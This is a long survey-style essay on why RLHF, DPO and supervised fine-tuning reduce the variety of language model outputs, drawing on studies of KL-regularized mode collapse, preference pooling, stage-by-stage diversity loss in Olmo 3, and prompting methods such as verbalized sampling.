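The second term rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), so if raters split 60/40 between two answers, the model produces them in that ratio. They also prove that no other penalty of this kind has this property, except those that differ only by terms that don't affect the solution.

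The plain version made OPT-1.3B produce garbled text. The text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable each word is on average, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 after ordinary training. Most possible strings of words are nonsense, and without a reference model nothing reliably stops the model from producing them. The researchers therefore applied the new penalty only to answers to which the reference model gave a reasonably high probability, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

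This compromise brought the models closer to the reward model's preferences. The gap between the two, measured by KL divergence on pairs of answers, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But matching those preferences more closely didn't make answers more varied by the paper's own measure, entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more widely. For Llama 2, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, and the answers became more than twice as long.

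People don't always want a model to give answers in the same proportions as raters prefer them. If 40 percent of raters prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, the model shouldn't give that answer 40 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues aim to match raters' preferences only on prompts without a single correct answer, where the response depends on opinion or taste.

### A tenth of a point, and an exact tie

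Maximization can have a stronger or weaker effect depending on the value of β that developers use. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider two answers that are equally likely at the start and whose scores differ by 0.1 points. On the Bradley-Terry scale, this means that about 52.5% of raters prefer the better-scoring answer. With β at 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, the ideal solution makes that answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. In their view, a model that loses its variety under these settings has solved the problem its developer set.

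They also compare a rare answer with a common one that scores lower. If the common answer starts out a hundred times as likely and the rare one scores 0.5 points more, the two end up equally likely when β is about 0.11. The rare answer becomes the more likely one only if β is smaller than that. Maximizing ratings therefore does not by itself favor familiar answers, and it can promote an unusual answer if raters like it enough.

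If two answers have exactly the same score, training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays as it was in the reference model whatever the value of β. Four equally good answers with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 keep those proportions. Ties alone don't narrow a model's output, but they don't help rare answers either. The ideal solution narrows output only if scores differ, which could come from a real majority preference, typicality bias or an error in the reward model.

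GX-Chen and colleagues use this result to design a correction that raises the scores of good answers the reference model rarely gives, by just enough to cancel their disadvantage. A developer sets a threshold for what counts as a good answer and takes the most likely good answer as an anchor. Every other good answer gets the anchor's score plus β times the logarithm of how many times more likely the anchor is. In the example with four answers and β at 0.1, the bonuses are 0.03, 0.07 and 0.14 points, and the ideal model gives each answer a quarter of the time. In terms of typicality bias, the correction sets α to −β, which makes γ zero.

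The test used a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, with another language model as the reward model. GRPO and RLOO are two standard reinforcement learning methods. In the last row, the KL penalty is measured in the opposite direction.

| Training | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
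| Corrected, usual penalty | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| Corrected, reversed penalty | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

Ordinary training made wording more varied and meaning slightly less so, and it hardly changed the number of distinct answers (margin of error about 0.25). The correction added more variety of wording and may have added some distinct answers, but it restored none of the lost variety of meaning. The effect of maximization in this experiment is much smaller than one might expect from the figure of 10^43, probably in part because real training stops long before it reaches the ideal solution. In the version published in 2026 at ICLR, another leading conference, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* still describes the loss of diversity as a result of the objective itself, whatever algorithm a developer uses.

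### Why tied answers can still collapse

In a simpler experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, training departed from the ideal solution in the other direction. They trained a model to write either "1" or "2" in a set format, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. In theory, the two numbers should have kept their original proportions. In all but one of the ordinary runs, with β between 0.001 and 0.03, the model ended up giving only one number, usually "1", which was more likely at the start. With the correction, many runs gave both numbers about equally often.

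Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. A model learns only from answers it actually gives, so a common answer receives more of the updates. In their simplified model of training, the logarithm of the ratio between answers i and j changes at the rate

p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the model writes "1" half the time, "2" a quarter of the time and something in the wrong format otherwise. The average reward is 0.75, so both numbers have an advantage of 0.25. The rate is 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06, which is positive. "1" pulls further ahead of "2" although the two are equally good.

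This is cumulative advantage, as in a Pólya urn. An answer grows because it is already common, and this can happen without visible votes. In Sinha and colleagues' equation, the ratio drifts only if there are some worse answers for the good ones to displace. If every answer the model gives earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the ratio stops changing, so their description of collapse as unavoidable even when rewards are equal goes further than the equation supports. The equation also leaves out the KL penalty, which can pull the model back towards its original proportions, though it was usually too weak to do so in the "1" or "2" experiment.

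The proposed remedy is to divide each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the current batch, so that an answer no longer gains an advantage from being common. In a test on a grid with four equally good targets, ordinary training settled mostly on one target, while the corrected version reached all four. The method requires a program that can tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and grid positions but much harder for poems or advice.

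### One score for people who disagree

Maximization determines how strongly a model favors the top-scoring answer. Which answer scores highest depends on how the reward model combines the choices of people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under ideal conditions, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

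Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that an answer with a higher actual win rate ends up with a higher score. Fitting adjusts each answer's score until its predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against any given set of rivals.

Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

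| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Sixty percent of the raters like A best, so A beats each of the others in a direct vote. B still gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these numbers puts B about 0.31 points above A. If the reference model gives all three answers equally often, the trained model gives B about 51 percent of the time with β at 1 and about 95 percent with β at 0.1, even though most raters prefer A.

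Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as rewarding broad acceptance over strong support. Critics of the rule have long objected that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. If this carries over to chatbots, a pooled score would penalize a daring joke or a firm opinion more than its average appeal deserves. But the rule only ranks answers and doesn't force a model to give just the top one. If the compromise answer was rare to begin with, moderate training on the score could increase variety.

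### When pooling does harm

Pooling also discards how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges and asks them whether they want information about Pell Grants, which are aid for students from low-income families. If 80 percent of users have high incomes and would rather see something else, only 20 percent of comparisons favour the information, however much it would help the other users. The trained chatbot then mentions the grants less often. A score based on average benefit could favour mentioning them. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that giving extra weight to extreme preferences can be dangerous, so the Borda count's neglect of intensity sometimes has advantages.

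They note that pooling does no such harm if people's departures from the average opinion follow the same pattern for every answer and are independent from one answer to the next. The reward model then ranks answers by how much people like them on average. These conditions may roughly hold for several sensible café names. They are less likely to hold for jokes about religion or answers about abortion, where some replies divide people much more than others.

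The paper's evidence from real data involves differences in raters' instructions rather than differences between people. In Anthropic's public comparisons, raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one for 3.7 percent of these prompts, and one trained only on the helpfulness ratings did so for 52.4 percent. Training on both sets gave 25.1 percent, an intermediate rate that fits neither set of ratings.

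### The winner depends on how developers collect the votes

The Borda result assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and pairs drawn evenly from all the answers. Changing how often each answer appears can change the winner. In the example above, B outscores A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the answers that raters see. After one round of training with β at 1, C's share falls to 11 percent. If the developer then had raters compare the new model's answers, A would outscore B.

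Near-copies have the opposite effect. Language models often produce the same answer in many phrasings, and Halpern and colleagues warn that each phrasing can count as a separate candidate. If half the sampled answers are paraphrases of C, B wins many more easy comparisons, although nobody's opinion has changed. The answers a model already gives often therefore affect how its other answers score.

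Many developers also collect several opinions on each pair of answers and fit the reward model only to the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests and B wins one, so the majority's favourite comes first after all. But the reward model can no longer distinguish a 60/40 split from unanimity, which widens the gap in scores that training then magnifies.

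*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites another exception, a 2025 proof by Xiao and others that RLHF follows the majority in each pair if only one person judges each comparison. Whether pooled ratings favour a compromise or the majority's favourite therefore depends on details of data collection that companies rarely publish, though in both cases only one answer gets the top score.

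### Minorities, and popular answers that lose

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that a single reward model must misrepresent some groups of raters. The minimum error for a group is larger when the group makes up a smaller share of the raters and when its preferences differ more from everyone else's.

They illustrated this with film reviews. Most raters wanted positive reviews and hardly cared about length, while a minority wanted short reviews and hardly cared whether they were positive. A short, positive review would have suited both groups, but the model trained on the pooled score wrote very positive reviews and did not keep them short. Pooling can therefore fail a minority even when its preferences don't conflict with the majority's, although the researchers built the two groups to be this distinct.

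One proposed solution sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group and trains the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. This protects minorities but still produces one model with one objective, so it doesn't guarantee varied answers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls for models that adapt to each user instead. It cites evidence that models often mispredict minority raters even when they predict the majority well.

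*Hidden Consensus* (2026) found that when participants could accept more than one answer to a prompt, at least one answer besides the winner also had majority support for 79 percent of the prompts. Making raters choose one answer from each pair hides this agreement, and the paper suggests that this format may create some of the convergence it seems to measure. A reward model only scores the runners-up lower, but with a weak penalty, a slightly lower score is enough to make an answer disappear.

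*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Shirali and others, who found that the gap between pooled RLHF and a plain average of people's choice probabilities depends on how widely their preferences are spread. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that raters who understand the pooling rule could exploit it. In the example with three answers, supporters of A could falsely rank B last, lowering B's average from 70 to 40 percent and putting A first.

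### Telling the causes apart

These mechanisms should lead a trained model to favour different answers. If typicality bias is the main cause, the model should favour what its base model already said most often. If the main cause is maximization of a real preference, the model should favour what raters like best, even if the base model rarely said it. Borda-style pooling should favour answers that few people dislike, including some that hardly anyone ranks first. Testing this last prediction requires records of which rater made each choice.

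Pooling, typicality bias and maximization also differ in how much they depend on human raters. Pooling does harm only when the people or the instructions behind the ratings disagree. Typicality bias can also come from an AI judge, as the GPT-4 preferences suggest. Maximizing any score that differs even slightly between answers narrows what the model says, whether the score comes from a thousand raters, one rater or a program. Replacing the raters would therefore leave much of the problem, but a stronger penalty or a corrected reward could reduce it with the same raters.

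## The view that other parts of training do most of the narrowing

The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning could also make a chatbot's answers more alike, especially if they come from only one or two other models. Using the same format for every conversation could have the same effect. Training a chatbot to make fewer mistakes could also reduce variety, because a question usually has more wrong answers than right ones.

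### A mistaken diagnosis in 2022

Much of the early suspicion of RLHF goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 forum post by a researcher who writes as janus. The post compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with an older base model, davinci. When janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there is no one answer to this question, often with over 99 percent of the probability on a single next word. When janus asked for a random number between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 hardly changed the replies about bugs, and at 1.9 they became incoherent.

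Janus blamed RLHF in the original title, but later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and added a correction. Janus had already discussed the model with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had questioned the assumption.

OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model to imitate answers that people had rated highly. The episode therefore shows that a model can collapse without reinforcement learning, but not whether this one would have collapsed without human ratings.

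A follow-up test in 2023 used some of the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and this model did not settle on 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the two trained models. Critics objected that the test measured only the next word. A model can vary its wording within a story and still end every story with a wedding party, as one early RLHF model did. One of these critics had also asked both models for poems and found the RLHF model much more monotonous.

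Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, studied 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write as different kinds of author. Hamilton attributes this to alignment, which here includes both instruction tuning and RLHF. Comparing finished commercial models can't separate their effects, so later researchers compared the same model before and after each stage.

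### Early comparisons of training stages

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts. They first trained it to imitate human-written summaries (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then applied RLHF with a reward model fitted to about 64,000 comparisons by paid raters. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from the SFT model and 16 from the RLHF model. The RLHF model's summaries varied much less in both wording and meaning. The two models scored about the same on a third measure, based on how often summaries contradict or imply one another.

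This is good evidence for the ratings view, since the raters were people and both versions came from the same SFT model. Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model without further training, by drawing 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeping the top-scoring one. Across different posts, the summaries chosen this way were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries, while the RLHF model's were slightly less varied. The reward model alone therefore doesn't explain the RLHF model's more uniform style, and the training on its scores must have contributed.

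In theory, a stronger KL penalty should keep the model closer to the more varied SFT model, but raising the penalty's weight, β, made the summaries of a given post less varied. Evidently, real training can change variety in the opposite direction from what the ideal solution predicts, as well as by a different amount.

The other awkward result came from models that follow general instructions, where Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF. They suspect this is because their measures suit short texts better than long answers. Another possible reason is that the SFT model had learned from answers by text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, which may have left little variety for RLHF to remove.

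Other comparisons disagree about which stage matters most. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024) found that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of next-word predictions and the variety of whole answers differently. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy and colleagues, 2024) reported that alignment reduces "conceptual diversity", which was tested partly through the colours that models associate with words.

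Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, blames DPO. Liu asked models factual questions ten times each and measured the share of questions for which all ten answers were near-copies. In one line of models, the share rose from zero in the base model to 1.5 percent after SFT and 4 percent after DPO. In Tülu 3, which also went through DPO, it was only 0.5 percent. In the finished chat version of Qwen3-14B, another open model, it was 28.5 percent, against 1 percent in its base model. Because the differences between developers are this large, a result from one model is weak evidence about another.

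*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the branching factor, roughly the number of realistic ways to continue a text at each step. In one set of models, the branching factor was 2.35 after SFT. DPO then lowered it to 2.17, and PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, lowered it to 2.19. In tests on OLMo 2, another model family, the stage that narrowed stories most depended on the training recipe and model size.

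Preference training doesn't always narrow output. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counts two answers as different only if the difference matters for the task, such as two approaches to a problem rather than two phrasings. By this measure, preference training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct caused no collapse in variety and sometimes increased it. But its developer had already post-trained that model, so much of the narrowing may have happened earlier.

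### Thirteen versions of one model

The most detailed comparison is *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026). They used Olmo 3 because the Allen Institute for AI releases its training data and a copy of the model after every training stage. They tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions, and drew 16 answers to each prompt.

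The versions form three lines of training.

- **Think** writes out its reasoning before it answers. In SFT it imitated about 2.3 million examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- **Instruct** answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but its SFT examples came from more sources, including several versions of GPT.
- **RL-Zero** skips SFT and DPO. The institute applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with separate versions for mathematics, code, following instructions and a general mix.

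The table shows how much the variety of meaning changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over all 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In both full lines, SFT removed more variety than the two later stages together. Instruct's 38 percent reflects two rounds of SFT, because its SFT started from Think's SFT model rather than the base model. The first round cut variety by 62 percent, and the second, on a broader set of examples, restored part of it. So SFT can also make a narrow model more varied, although Karouzos and colleagues caution that some of the recovery may come just from retraining a collapsed model.

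DPO reduced the variety of answers much more in Instruct than in Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to Think's answers already being less varied before DPO. If nearly all of a model's answers are alike, the preferred and rejected answers in a pair both resemble what it would say anyway, so DPO has little effect. When a model's answers are more varied, DPO removes the less typical ones. This makes it hard to determine how much each stage contributes to the narrowing, since a stage can remove only the variety that earlier stages have left. DPO might have caused most of the loss if it had come first.

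Averages over 15 tasks also don't show which tasks lost variety at which stage. The next table uses the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct answers among the 16.

| Task and line | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Think | 6.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Stories, Instruct | 6.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Contested questions (PRISM), Think | 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
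| Contested questions (PRISM), Instruct | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| News summaries (XSum), Think | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| News summaries (XSum), Instruct | 5.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Even in the Instruct line, well over four fifths of the loss of variety in stories and answers to contested questions had occurred by the end of SFT, before preference training began. A popularity effect would matter most in these tasks. News summaries in the Instruct line lost nearly as much variety during DPO as they had by the end of SFT. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that preference training narrowed summaries but not answers to general instructions.

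On the story task, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Think therefore tells similar stories in many different words. On contested questions, its answers still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, but Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects a range of opinions or inconsistency.

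RL-Zero kept its variety in creative writing, which is evidence against the idea that maximizing any score must collapse a model's output. But its rewards didn't cover creative writing, and an AI judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with over 97 percent for Think and Instruct. Reinforcement learning could narrow answers sharply where a reward did apply. On school mathematics problems, the final stage of Instruct's training removed 37 percent of the base model's variety.

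### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

Losing some of this variety does users no harm. Suppose a base model answers a problem 16 times and gets it right eight times, making a different mistake in each of the other eight. If training makes all 16 answers right, they will differ less, even if the model still uses every correct method it used before.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from the loss of good ones on six tasks where a program can check the answers. They measured the average difference in meaning among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. If variety falls among all answers but not among the correct ones, the model has only stopped making mistakes, but if it falls among the correct ones too, the model has lost some good answers.

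| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Programming, MBPP test | 38% |
| Programming, HumanEval test | under 10% |

Removing mistakes therefore explains nearly all of the loss on one programming test but less than half of it in mathematics. Narrowing beyond that makes it less useful to sample several answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56 to 80 percent. It raised Think's by only 0.4 points, partly because Think was already right 93 percent of the time and partly because its 16 answers were nearly identical.

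Nobody can make the same split for stories or opinions, because they have no correct answer to check against. We therefore don't know how much of the fall from 6.9 to 2.6 distinct stories is only a loss of rambling.

### Why imitation narrows, and when it doesn't

A model that learned its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples perfectly would give each answer as often as the examples do, so SFT doesn't inherently favor a single answer. Skobelev and colleagues proved that a model's collision probability (the chance that two independently sampled answers match) differs from its target's by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions. If the divergence is 0.01, the collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1.

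Imperfect learning can make a model's answers less varied or more varied than people's choices. Suppose people choose between two answers evenly, which gives a collision probability of 0.5. Training on a small sample might produce a model that splits 60/40 or, with equal chance, one that splits 40/60. These errors cancel on average, but each model has a collision probability of 0.52, so chance errors make a model slightly too narrow. Systematic errors can outweigh this effect and make the model too varied.

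To test this on human data, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models typically gave between a third and two thirds as many effective answers as people did. With enough examples, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started out less varied than human programmers and others more varied, and training on human solutions moved both groups closer to the human level.

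A model trained by imitation copies the variety of its sources, and two related teacher models offer much less variety than thousands of people would. *Learning by Surprise* (2024) supports this, finding that Llama 2 lost linguistic variety when fine-tuned on AI-written documents but not when fine-tuned on human-written ones. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want varied output not to rely on one or two teachers. They also note that Think and Instruct ended up about equally narrow despite their different examples, so broader examples may delay the loss without preventing it.

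### Favourites from pretraining

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the narrowing further, to the text prediction that produces the base model. They gave versions of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 100 open-ended requests and sampled 50 answers to each. After SFT, the answers to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly.

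They then tested whether the SFT examples cause this. They fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics. For four of the five topics, the model still favoured one image, such as a river for time. It can't have learned to do so from the SFT examples, since none of these images appeared in them.

Next they added one metaphor for each topic. When the added metaphor used the model's most common image for that topic, 48 to 92 percent of the new metaphors used it too. When it used the sixth most common image, 1 to 12 percent did. When it compared time to a sandwich or hope to ice cream, none of the new metaphors repeated the image, and 48 percent of those about time still compared it to a river.

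Fortier and colleagues go too far in concluding that SFT can reveal and strengthen a model's favourites but not introduce new ones. Their own model learned an implausible image for time after seeing the same metaphor five to seven times. That is a small number even in a set of about a thousand examples, and a phrase that a teacher model repeats could appear thousands of times in a set of two million. Fortier and colleagues also found that frequency in pretraining text doesn't by itself predict which answers a model converges on, so the origin of the favourites remains unclear.

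The experiment also makes typicality bias harder to identify. That bias could explain why a trained model favours its base model's most common answers, but Fortier and colleagues produced the same pattern without any ratings. Finding it in a commercial chatbot therefore wouldn't show that raters caused it.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a later analysis of the same two model families, gives preference training a larger role. It finds that answers from different models continue to grow more like one another in meaning during preference optimization, although some differences in the form of the text become larger.

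### Chat templates

A chat template is the fixed set of markers that shows a model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) found that these templates significantly reduce the variety of meaning and topic in the output of instruction-tuned models, compared with simpler prompts. Developers typically use the markers throughout SFT and later training, so they may act as a cue for the narrow style the model learned there. *Mysteries of mode collapse* contains an early hint of this. In its example, text-davinci-002 chose random numbers fairly evenly when the request looked like a Python programming session, but much less evenly when the same code appeared inside a chat.

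The reasoning format doesn't explain all of the narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues made Think answer without writing out its reasoning first, and report that this restored no variety. But their detailed figures show that summaries became about twice as varied in meaning, though those of news articles also became much worse. Answers to contested questions stayed almost as alike as before, so for opinions, at least, the narrowing doesn't depend on the reasoning format.

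### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, traced one repeated pattern to its training data. They asked four current models for 20,000 stories, using prompts as simple as "write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51 percent of the stories and a character called Elias in 26 percent. In 88 percent of the stories, there was at least one word from a list of 11 that included "lighthouse", "keeper", "Elias", "Mara" and "clockmaker".

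These 11 words are rare in published fiction, where "Elias" appears about 900 times less often than in the models' stories. They are also rare in the web text used to pretrain Olmo 3, one of the four models. Olmo 3's later training data contain 78,958 stories, and 3,053 of them, about 4 percent, include any of the words. Most of the rest are fan fiction, humour and other genres, including some adult material.

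Hamilton and Mimno argue that frequency in the data can't explain the lighthouse. Even in the stories among the example answers, "Elias" appears 46 times less often than in the generated ones, so something must have amplified a small minority of examples. They suggest that alignment steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave the harmless lighthouse keeper as one of the few safe choices, but they haven't tested this.

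The pattern becomes more common at each stage of training.

| Stage | Stories | Share with any of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO (preferred answers only) | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The rise fits the view that preference training amplifies a pattern, but doesn't prove it. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers in the DPO data. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, the comparisons gave no signal in favour of lighthouses. The overall share of 4 percent may also understate the examples' influence. Many of the training stories answer requests for particular characters or plots, but lighthouses are concentrated in generic fiction, which is closer to what a bare request for a story calls for.

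### How much room is left for human ratings

The stage comparisons are strong evidence against one version of the ratings view, in which a model is varied before preference training and narrow after it. In Olmo 3, the largest losses of variety in stories and opinions came before preference training. The later losses aren't evidence about human raters, because Olmo 3's DPO data consist largely of pairs that match a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, plus pairs judged by GPT models, and its reinforcement learning used automatic rewards. The 23 percent that Instruct lost at DPO could come from maximizing a preference, or from an AI judge favoring typical answers, but it can't show that pooling people's choices caused the loss. Of the stage comparisons with published details, the summarization experiment by Kirk and colleagues tests human ratings most directly, and in that experiment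 the ratings did narrow the output.

Ratings may also have shaped the SFT examples themselves. OpenAI trained GPT-4, one of the sources for Instruct's SFT data, with RLHF, and DeepSeek also used preference reward models to train R1, one of Think's two teachers. If ratings had already narrowed these teachers, a model that imitates them inherits the narrowing, which then appears as a loss at SFT when training stages are compared. None of these studies measures how much of the loss is inherited this way.

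An experiment could measure how much of the narrowing comes from ratings. A developer would fine-tune one copy of a base model on answers from many different people, a second on answers from a teacher model trained on human ratings, and a third on answers from the same teacher before that training. If the second copy were much narrower than the third, ratings would be responsible for part of the narrowing that now seems to come from imitation. Training the first copy further on human comparisons would then show how much variety ratings remove from a model that still has most of it.

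## The view that the variety is hidden rather than lost

The loss of variety in a model's answers may be smaller than it looks, whichever stage of training causes it. One answer can contain several viewpoints, so readers may see as many views as before even if the answers are all alike. Much of a base model's variety is also useless, and a trained model may offer more answers worth having. Finally, training may change only how a model replies to a plain request, leaving it able to give other answers if asked differently.

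### Several viewpoints in one answer

The Overton window is the range of opinions the public considers acceptable at a given time. A model shows Overton pluralism if a single answer presents the whole range of reasonable views on a question. It shows distributional pluralism if its answers take different sides and many of them together cover that range.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that training replaced much of the variety between answers with variety within each answer. They compared the base model Llama 2 7B with its chat version, which Meta trained on example answers and human ratings. Their prompts included 434 short questions on controversial topics. They drew five answers to each and had GPT-4 classify every answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chat model's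 gave both. The chat model was also more consistent from one answer to the next, and its answers were 11 times as long.

The researchers then looked for useful material that the chat model had dropped. When a base model's answer contained something that the chat model's answer did not, GPT-4 usually rated the base model's answer as unhelpful. This suggests that training removed little of value. But GPT-4 judged both what was missing and what was helpful, and it was itself trained with RLHF, so it may rate an unusual opinion as unhelpful for the same reasons that a chat model doesn't offer it.

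The argument works best for questions with a few well-known positions. It works less well for writing a short story or naming a café, because one story can't contain five different ones and a café needs only one name. Even on contested questions, all readers get the same selection of views in much the same order. Giving both sides isn't always a good answer, since one of the test questions is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. Some researchers now train models directly to present several views in one answer, as in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026).

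### More good answers, but more alike

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety matters only among answers that are good enough to use. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that describe the input but not the program's purpose. A program counts as valid if it runs without errors and returns a result on every test input. Two programs count as the same if they return the same results, even if their code differs. For 100 story prompts, they used a language model to judge quality and similarity.

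By ordinary measures, preference training often made models less varied. But when Shypula and colleagues counted only good answers, preference-trained models scored higher on variety than both base and SFT models, in code and in stories. In code, the valid programs were less varied after preference training, but there were so many more of them that the total variety still rose.

An invented example shows why this matters less for similarity between users. Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 20 work, and all 20 do different things. A trained model also writes 100, of which 80 work, but 50 of those do the same thing and the other 30 each do something different. Someone who collects every working program gets 31 different ones from the trained model and 20 from the base model. But if two people each take one working program at random from the trained model's output, they have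 a 39 percent chance of getting programs that do the same thing, compared with zero for the base model.

The finding is therefore useful to people who generate many answers and sort through them, such as researchers producing test data. But most chatbot users take the first acceptable answer, so the similarity of the acceptable answers matters most to them.

### Asking for a set of answers

Verbalized sampling is the best-known attempt to bring out a trained model's variety without further training. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed it together with their theory of typicality bias, change only the request:

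1. The request asks for five answers instead of one, each with a probability.
2. It tells the model to sample at random from all possible answers, or only from unusual ones with a probability below 0.10.
3. The model writes all five in one reply, so each new answer depends on the ones before it.
4. Anyone who needs more than five repeats the request, because quality drops if the model has to write too many at once.

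On this view, a collapsed model gives its most likely reply to any request. When the request is for a joke about coffee, that reply is a single joke. In one example, the model answered five times out of five that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. But the most likely reply to a request for several jokes with their probabilities is a varied set.

Their test with US states supports this. When asked directly for a state, a model named California 95 percent of the time and Texas almost all the rest. When the researchers asked it for states with a probability for each and averaged ten replies, the percentages closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text. In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did and recovered 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity. Human ratings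 rose by 25.7 percent, and the researchers found no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

But the benefit may come from the list rather than the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared requests for all possible answers with and without probabilities. Its score is the total quality of the distinct answers, as a percentage of the best possible result. The table shows the scores for 200 answers to each open-ended question.

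| Request | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List all answers | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| List all answers with probabilities | 23.8 | 19.6 |
| Verbalized-sampling wording without probabilities | 24.6 | 16.9 |
| Verbalized-sampling wording with probabilities | 25.5 | 17.5 |

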